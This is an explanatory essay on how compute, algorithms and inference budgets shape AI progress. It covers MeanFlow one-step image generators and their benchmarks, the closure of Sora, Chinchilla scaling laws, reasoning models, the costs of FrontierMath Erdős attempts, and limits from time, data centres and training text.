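A one-step generator has more to learn than an ordinary flow model, because it needs the average velocity over every interval as well as the velocity at each point. In *Understanding, Accelerating, and Improving MeanFlow Training*, Kim, Go and colleagues found that, with training fixed at 80 passes, one-step pictures were better when the first passes trained only the velocity at each point. Adding noise just 3 percent the size of the velocity to that part of the training made the one-step pictures much worse. Training on short intervals improved the network's velocity estimates, but training on long intervals made them worse, and a one-step generator has to cross the longest interval.

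Standard MeanFlow trains on short and long intervals together from the start. Kim and colleagues instead give an interval of length Δ the weight

1 − s + λs(1 − Δ),

where s falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training and λ is a constant that keeps the average weight at 1 at the start. Long intervals count for little early on, and by the end all intervals count equally. They combined this with an existing technique for choosing more useful values of t. Their largest network reached the original FID of 3.43 in about 2.5 times fewer passes, which would be roughly 96 instead of 240. When it trained for all 240, it scored 2.87. A smaller network of 459 million weights scored 3.47, nearly as good as the original 676 million, and a smaller network also makes every later picture cheaper.

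The change keeps the work per training example about the same, so compute should fall in proportion to the number of passes. On the figures above, training would drop from about 920 million evaluations to 370 million. For a generator that makes only 100,000 pictures, this saves about eleven times as much compute as cutting the evaluations per picture from 500 to one.

Other few-step methods train for much longer. Inductive moment matching, an earlier method that Kim and colleagues list for comparison, took 3,840 passes and had an FID of 7.77 with two evaluations. MeanFlow's FID with two evaluations falls from 2.93 to 2.20 when training goes from 240 passes to 1,000. Some of the improvement in FID therefore came from extra training compute, which a table listing only evaluations per picture doesn't show.

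Step distillation requires a slower teacher model, which a developer must train first unless it already has a suitable one or can download one. Many methods also need a large set of the teacher's pictures or several rounds of distillation. If a student needs a million pictures from a teacher that takes 500 evaluations for each, generating them takes 500 million evaluations, more than half of a standard MeanFlow training run.

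### Is one step enough?

Published scores make it hard to tell how much quality one-step generators lose, because each research group chooses its own number of steps and guidance strength. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), from Harvard's AI and Robotics Lab, compares eight generators under common settings. Three can work in one step: MeanFlow, improved MeanFlow and SoFlow, another method that needs no teacher. The other five take many steps and include SiT and two well-known text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1. Where the software allowed it, the Harvard team ran each generator with one step and with 25, at a guidance strength of 7 and at the strength its developers recommend.

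FID, one of the four measures used, detects a lack of variety or a general difference from real photographs, but it doesn't measure whether a particular picture shows what the user requested.

The Inception Score uses the same image-recognition network as a classifier. For each picture x, the network gives a probability p(y|x) for every class y, and the score is

exp(average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))),

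where p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all the pictures and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The score is high if the network is confident about each picture and the pictures together cover many classes. Real photographs play no part in it. A generator that drew the same perfect goldfish every time someone requested a goldfish would lose nothing.

CLIP Score measures how well a picture matches a caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish", using a network trained on pictures and their captions. PickScore estimates which pictures people would prefer, using a network trained on people's choices between generated pictures.

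These results use ImageNet's validation photographs as the reference, with each generator at its recommended guidance. The first number in each pair is for one step and the second is for 25. RAE is a many-step generator trained on ImageNet. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Generator | FID | Inception Score | CLIP Score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow (small) | 10.00 → 7.74 | 150 → 205 | 29.4 → 29.9 | 19.5 → 19.8 |
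| Improved MeanFlow | 3.85 → 5.62 | 286 → 337 | 30.2 → 30.4 | 20.1 → 20.4 |
| SoFlow | 3.97 → 11.56 | 239 → 363 | 30.0 → 31.0 | 20.0 → 20.7 |
| RAE | 302.76 → 2.61 | 3 → 256 | 24.1 → 30.3 | 18.7 → 20.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 186.03 → 20.14 | 3 → 215 | 24.5 → 32.1 | 18.6 → 22.0 |
| FLUX.1 | 196.95 → 25.67 | 4 → 149 | 25.0 → 31.0 | 19.1 → 22.1 |

The many-step generators fail badly in one step. Among the one-step generators, extra steps worsened FID for improved MeanFlow and SoFlow but improved the other three measures for every generator run at both settings. A developer would therefore choose one step for improved MeanFlow based on FID alone, but more steps based on PickScore.

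Strong guidance has a similar effect. At 25 steps, raising MeanFlow's guidance from 1 to 7 worsened its FID from 7.74 to 25.12 and raised its PickScore from 19.8 to 20.5. Extra steps, like guidance, may make generated images of goldfish easier to recognize but less varied than real ones, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

The paper's text also attributes the improvement in SiT's FID from 22.44 to 3.83 to extra steps, but its tables contradict this. SiT never ran in one step, because its solver sets the number of steps automatically. The two scores also come from runs with different guidance, 7 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The run with the worse score used more evaluations, an average of 156 per image compared with 63.

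Extra steps close only a small part of the gap between the one-step generators and the best text-to-image models. Improved MeanFlow's PickScore rose by 0.28 when it used 25 steps instead of one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, also at 25 steps, scored 1.91 above improved MeanFlow's one-step result, so the extra steps closed about a seventh of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 8 billion weights and learned from a large collection of captioned pictures, whereas improved MeanFlow learned from ImageNet alone. If training does explain most of the remaining gap, closing it will take more training compute rather than more steps.

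The Harvard team also points to distorted faces and scuba divers in pictures from the two MeanFlow generators, even at 25 steps. The team judged sample pictures itself, without a panel of human judges, and tested a small version of MeanFlow. Its FIDs also differ from those the developers report (3.85 versus 1.70 for improved MeanFlow), so the scores are more useful for comparisons within the benchmark than with other papers.

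One result favours the one-step generators. The team collected 25,252 photographs from the web, covering 757 of ImageNet's classes, to compare the generators' output with images unlike their training data. Against these photographs, improved MeanFlow had an FID of 10.64 in one step and RAE had 10.79 in 25 steps, so the extra steps gave RAE no advantage on this test.

### From a thousand labels to any sentence

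ImageNet generators produce images from 1,000 fixed categories. A text prompt can specify a red cup to the left of a blue book, and a generator that swaps the colours has failed even if the picture looks good.

*Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* adapts MeanFlow to BLIP3o-NEXT, a 3-billion-weight text-to-image model already trained to generate images in 30 steps. The adaptation used about 170,000 examples and no separate teacher model. It raised the model's one-step score on GenEval, which measures how well images match their prompts, from 0.46 to 0.74. The adapted model scores 0.85 in two steps and 0.90 in four, compared with the original's 0.91 in 30.

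The one-step version handled simple requests well and made most of its mistakes on complicated ones. It scored 0.98 on prompts for a single object, compared with 1.00 in four steps. On prompts that give two objects different colours, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.76. The one-step score also took 90,000 training updates, while the four-step score took 60,000. In this case, developers can use less compute on each picture by using more in training, but the one-step results are still worse.

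The paper's explanation is that category labels are easy to tell apart, while sentences with similar meanings can differ in subtle ways that the network encoding the text may not capture. A one-step generator can't correct an early misreading in later steps, as a multi-step generator can. The same method failed on SANA-1.5, which has a different text encoder. SANA-1.5 normally scores 0.81 in 20 steps, but the adapted version scored 0.50 in four, and retraining it on the same data as BLIP3o-NEXT didn't help. Two models are thin evidence for the explanation, but they show that a method that works on one text-to-image model may not work on another.

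Four-step generation is easier to justify than one-step generation. On GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts, the distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.68 in four steps, while the ordinary version scores 0.71 in 28. The fast version of FLUX.1 scores 0.69 in four steps, and the slow version scores 0.66 in 50. For free-text prompts, developers can therefore already cut the number of steps by a factor of about 7 to 12 with little or no loss in prompt matching.

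### The time people spend choosing

A picture that doesn't match the prompt costs its user time as well as compute. Suppose a person looks at each picture for five seconds and tries again if it is wrong. If each step takes a tenth of a second and a picture is right with probability p, the average time to get a right one is

(5 + 0.1 × steps) / p.

Using the GenEval scores as rough values of p, with the adapted BLIP3o-NEXT for up to four steps and the original for 30, gives:

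| Steps | Time, all prompts | Time, prompts with two colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 s | 10.9 s |
| 2 | 6.1 s | 7.9 s |
| 4 | 6.0 s | 7.1 s |
| 30 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |

The one-step version makes each picture fastest, but the user gets a usable picture sooner with the four-step version. For prompts with two colours, even the 30-step original gets there sooner than the one-step version. The one-step version uses the least compute, averaging 1.35 steps per correct picture over all prompts, against 4.4 for the four-step version and 33 for the original. The two times in the formula are assumptions, and a slower chip or a user who checks pictures faster would change the order. But once a picture takes a fraction of a second to make, the user spends most of the wait checking it, so speeding up generation further helps very little.

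People choose a book cover or an advertisement by taste and may spend hours revising it. A fast generator helps because they can change a few words of the prompt and see the effect at once, but it may also leave them with many more pictures to look through.

### Video and the end of Sora

Video needs far more compute than still pictures, even with the same number of steps. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If the generator compresses every four frames into one, it still handles 60 times as much data as for one picture. Many generators also use attention, in which every patch of the picture exchanges information with every other patch. The compute for attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so it could be 3,600 times as much for the clip, though designers can reduce it by limiting which patches interact. Even if total compute grew only 60-fold, a clip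 made in one step would take more than a similar picture made in 50 steps.

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, is the best-known case of a video product losing out to other uses of the same chips. OpenAI released the second version with its own app in September 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April.

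OpenAI mentioned compute only in passing when it announced that it was shutting down Sora. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson says that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora researchers will continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI dropped Sora "in part" to free computing resources for coding and business products that would run on a new model, code-named Spud. In the same article, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, says the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that the company was concentrating on Spud and AI agents, according to China Daily (2026).

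But OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen by 45 percent by January. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) says that the app seemed to use a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought Sora was behind competing video models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes an effort to simplify the company's products. BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* repeats a figure of more than $15 million a day for running Sora but gives no source, so this report does not rely on it.

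Sora's closure is good evidence that compute was scarce at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, because the company had to choose which products would get it, but weaker evidence that the compute needed to generate video was the deciding factor. An app with falling downloads and poor revenue might have closed even if chips had been plentiful, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google continued with video. None of these accounts gives the number of evaluations a Sora clip took, so we can't tell from them whether a generator with fewer steps would have survived. OpenAI kept generating still images, and its notice about Sora directs visitors to ChatGPT's image generator.

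Sora may also return under another company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI is discussing access to the model with a film-making start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. The start-up would use Sora to sell software and other services. If the deal goes through, Sora may still be worth running outside OpenAI for customers who will pay enough for its compute.

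## What more training compute and more thinking time buy

The prediction error of language models falls in a regular way as training compute grows, so the improvement from more compute is relatively easy to predict. Researchers describe this fall with formulas called scaling laws. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known one, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, derived by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights.

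### The scaling law

At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its error there is −ln p. The average of this error over many tokens is the loss, and lower is better. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, the loss is roughly

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Even a perfect model would still have the loss E, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few weights, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little training text.

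Each training token takes about six FLOP per weight, two to run the network and four to correct the weights. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a fixed C has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, then, the two penalties stay in the same proportion whatever the budget, and they shrink together as C grows:

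L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154).

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). The table starts from the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the model it trained to test the law, and each row uses the best split between model size and training data. The last column is e^(−L), the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token.

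| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.240 | 1.930 | 14.5% |
| 10 times as much | 0.169 | 1.859 | 15.6% |
| 100 times | 0.118 | 1.808 | 16.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.083 | 1.773 | 17.0% |
| Perfect model | 0 | 1.690 | 18.5% |

The exact exponent is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Epoch AI, criticized how Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula and found their error margins implausibly narrow. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives values from 0.155 to 0.178, depending on the fit. At 0.178, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90. Some papers quote much smaller exponents because they measure something else. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out that 0.154 applies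 only to the reducible loss, and that a single power law fitted to the total loss in the same data has an exponent of about 0.05.

### Why algorithms and compute multiply

Researchers express the value of a better algorithm as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new one. If an algorithm has a gain of g, the reducible loss becomes

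L − E = k · (gC)^(−0.154),

where k is a constant. An algorithm with a gain of 10 therefore does exactly what ten times the chips would do, and moves a developer from the first row of the table to the second. A developer that gets both the algorithm and the chips moves to the third.

Tenfold gains are rare. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and once in a while 10 times. It takes thirteen gains of 1.2 times to equal one tenfold gain, if they don't overlap. Chinchilla owed its success to a better division of compute between model size and training text, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates was worth as much as 1.75 to 4 times the compute.

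Under this formula, one percent more compute and a one percent better algorithm each lower the reducible loss by 0.154 percent. Which of them is the bottleneck therefore depends on how hard it is to get another percent of each, which the scaling law doesn't measure.

### From loss to ability

A lower loss in predicting web text matters only if the model also gets better at the tasks people use it for. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, gives some of the cleanest evidence on this. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute but had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3 percent.

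The difference in test scores was much larger. On MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, the average rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent. A seemingly trivial fall in loss can evidently matter a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues also made a few other, minor changes to the training.

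The gains were uneven, though. Chinchilla predicted every kind of text in a large test collection better than Gopher, but it scored worse in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, where it got 32 percent to Gopher's 37. Prediction loss is an average over all text, so it can improve while a particular skill doesn't.

Test scores are also limited to a range. On MMLU, random guessing gets 25 percent, and no model can get more than 100. If scores follow an S-shaped curve between these limits, as researchers often assume, the same improvement in loss raises scores much more for a model in the middle than for a very weak or very strong one. Developers can also improve a model's abilities after it has finished learning to predict text, in ways the formula doesn't cover. This has become the most important gap between loss and ability for the argument about compute.

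### How fast training runs have grown

Developers have responded to the scaling law's poor returns by greatly increasing compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, mainly because each dollar spent on chips buys more computing than it used to. Costs still seem to be rising faster than they were. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found growth of about 2.8 times a year for the largest models.

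If training compute grows 5 times a year, the scaling law implies that compute alone reduces the reducible loss by about 22 percent a year. The reducible loss then takes 2.8 years to halve, by which time a training run costs about 33 times as much. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and around $500 million. A run costing 33 times as much would cost about $17 billion. That is a huge sum for one model, but Anthropic would spend it in under six months at its recent rate of spending on compute and infrastructure.

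The figure of 5 times a year describes the models that used the most compute, which weren't always the best ones. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly beat its rivals. The recent part of the trend is also less certain, because there is little public information about the training compute of closed models after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges.

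### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-5. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding.

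A change in how OpenAI used its compute probably explains this. The scaling law describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then makes the model more useful, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made post-training far more productive. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it required much less additional compute because post-training started from such a small base.

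Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and bring about the same benefit as tripling the pretraining, which would cost another $400 million. Alternatively, with the new methods, a developer can keep post-training at $2 million, cut pretraining to $20 million and get the same performance as before, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

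Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 would presumably have produced a still better model, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and compute to do it. Post-training takes many experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model, and specially prepared data that OpenAI may not have had. Competitors were also making progress. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

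GPT-5 is good evidence that the best model needn't have the largest final training run, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI needed less compute to make progress. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

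This advantage was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from one percent of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months, after which tripling it would cost about as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but with so little public data on closed models, it is hard to tell whether this prediction was correct.

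### Models that think before they answer

The new methods of 2024 produced reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train it mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward the chains that lead to correct answers. These long chains use more tokens, and so more inference compute, on each question.

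Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated the gain from reasoning training in terms of pretraining compute. They took a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their pretraining compute and test scores. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the pretraining compute of the ordinary model the reasoning model was probably built from. For o1 and GPT-4o, the ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Other tests and pairs of models gave ratios from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

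A gain of 10 corresponds to a 30 percent cut in the reducible loss, or about 17 months of growth in training compute at 5 times a year. But the estimate is rough, because Ho and Berg had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the tests they examined showed no improvement, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken, and OpenAI reportedly saw little benefit in personal writing.

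Part of the gain also comes from longer thinking rather than better training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which allowed Ho and Berg to separate the two effects. Each accounted for roughly half of the gain, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3 from better training multiplied by a factor of about 3 from longer thinking. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and this extra computation is needed for every answer.

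Suppose a developer can reach the same performance with either an ordinary model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train or a reasoning model that takes 10²⁵. At 20 training tokens per weight, the ordinary model has about 913 billion weights and the reasoning model 289 billion. If the ordinary model answers in 1,000 tokens and the reasoning model in 10,000, the ordinary model uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer and the reasoning model 5.8 × 10¹⁵. The reasoning model saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses an extra 4 × 10¹⁵ on every answer, which cancels the saving after about 23 billion answers. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that point in just over three weeks.

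Most questions don't need 10,000 tokens of thought, and for those that do, better answers may well be worth the extra compute. Reasoning models have coincided with faster progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Algorithms made reasoning models possible, but these models also moved a lot of computing from training to use.

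### What a bigger thinking budget buys

Open problems in mathematics are a good way to test how much extra thinking time helps, since no model can have been trained on the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which Epoch AI published in September 2026, collects 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

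Five models each got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it did better with roughly half as many tokens for the same money. On these problems, a better model solved more than a weaker one that could think for longer.

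Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and changes to the software around the model. These attempts brought the number of solved conjectures to five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
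| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |

Conjecture 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Each time the model solved it or either of the two conjectures above it in the table, the solution cost more than $300, so the larger budgets clearly helped. But Epoch AI completed two to five attempts on each of 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all 172 failed. These problems need either far more thinking than the budgets allowed or a better model.

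Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The benchmark figure is probably too low, because OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra and the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's instead. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, which would bring the benchmark run to about $37,000. Either way, the extra attempts cost around $60,000 or more for each additional conjecture solved. Returns seem to diminish here too, although the extra attempts weren't a controlled experiment and some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again.

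The cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook. In Epoch AI's experiment, the cheapest successes for the five conjectures cost less than $1,600 in total, but including failed attempts raises the cost per solved conjecture from about $300 to $44,000. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find solutions to ten other open problems would cost roughly $2,000, according to a quote in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It is unclear whether that figure includes failed attempts.

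The scores may also understate how good the models are at mathematics, because the models had to translate their arguments into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it. The list of unsolved problems is also shrinking fast. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

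### Time is a separate limit

One of the successful attempts at conjecture 1 took 84 hours, so it would have failed under the benchmark's 72-hour limit, however much of the budget was left. A single attempt cost only about $10 to $20 an hour. Running several attempts side by side is easy, but each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the previous ones, so extra chips can't speed up one chain very much.

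Training runs face a different time limit. They have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and this can't go on for ever, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, and has to settle on its chips and methods when the run begins. If useful computing per dollar grows at a rate g, a run that starts T years before the date achieves

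effective compute ∝ T · e^(−gT).

A longer training run has more time to compute but must start earlier, with worse hardware and algorithms. The best length is T = 1/g years, where g is the combined annual growth rate of hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, if they can get them in time.

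Getting them takes longer as the amounts increase. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI gives these estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
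| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Epoch AI concluded that a company on OpenAI's path would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2035 rather than 2030, as the simple trend suggested. The estimates are rough, and some builders are much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of capacity. The short end is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

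The predicted slowdown had not reached OpenAI by the end of 2025. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But part of this growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Soon after that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

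A developer can adopt a better algorithm without building a new data center. In any given month, its stock of chips is more or less fixed, and better algorithms are the quickest way to get more from them. Over several years, it can change both its chips and its algorithms.

### Data and other limits on training

The scaling law has a term for text as well as for weights, and text may run out. The best split is about 20 tokens per weight, so the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 5 times a year, a developer needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. A run of Grok 4's size, if all of it went into pretraining, would need about 40 trillion tokens. Longterm Wiki relays an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of good text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per weight, that stock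 is enough for a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is about 54 times larger than Grok 4 and would take two and a half years to reach on the current trend.

In practice the text may run out sooner. The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

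More compute would still help after the text ran out, but less than before. If D stays at 300 trillion, only the penalty for too few weights can shrink. By the formula, the next tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 15 percent instead of 30, and the one after that by 8 percent. This extrapolates far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and it assumes that the model trains on each text only once. Data would then be a strong candidate for the bottleneck in pretraining.

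Developers can work around a shortage of text by training on the same text several times or having one model write training material for another. The second option requires more compute, since generating text takes chips too. It may also change how the loss falls, so the scaling law is a poor guide to the results. Reasoning models need less new text, but their training requires large numbers of hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and somebody has to design those problems.

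Electricity looks like a less serious constraint, at least in the largest countries over the next year or so. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5 percent of the country's generating capacity, which is a lot but probably manageable. The same demand would take up half of France's capacity.

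Developers may also decide not to use the compute they have. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training for safety reasons, not for lack of chips. During such a pause, one percent more compute adds nothing to the run on hold, so compute isn't the bottleneck for that run. Better safeguards, or better evidence that the existing ones work, would do more to restart it. The company can often use the chips for other work in the meantime. A pause also doesn't suggest that more training has stopped making models more capable. If the developers thought it had, they would have less reason to worry about what the training might produce.

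## How fast algorithms reduce the compute a language model needs

OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy spent $73 training nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about six in this roughly 600-fold drop. That would leave a factor of about a hundred for better training methods, better text and more efficient use of the chips.

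Researchers often call most of this "algorithmic progress" and measure it as the fall in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Their estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

### Two ways to measure it

The direct way to measure how much algorithms have improved is to fix a level of performance and find the model that reaches it with the least compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match it with 1/44 of the compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

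This method needs little theory, but it does need several comparable models whose training compute is known. Few such models exist, so one odd pair can ruin the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a careless analyst could compound this fivefold monthly gain over a year and conclude that algorithms improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, annually.

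The other way is to collect many models and fit a formula to their compute, release dates and performance. A simple one is

score = k · log₁₀(compute) + b.

Here k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds, and b covers everything else. The analyst calls any rise in b over time algorithmic progress.

Suppose a developer's model scores 40 in 2022 and its successor, using ten times the compute, scores 60 in 2024. An analyst believes that ten times the compute adds 10 points. The other 10 points are as much as another tenfold increase in compute would have added, so the analyst concludes that algorithms became ten times more efficient in two years, or by a factor of 3.2 a year.

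But the developer may have kept the same algorithm and removed junk from the training text. The formula doesn't account for the text, so the analyst would attribute the gain from cleaner data to a better algorithm. Or the developer may have changed neither the algorithm nor the text, and ten times the compute may really add 20 points to models of this size. In that case, the whole improvement came from scale, and the analyst was wrong to credit half of it to better algorithms.

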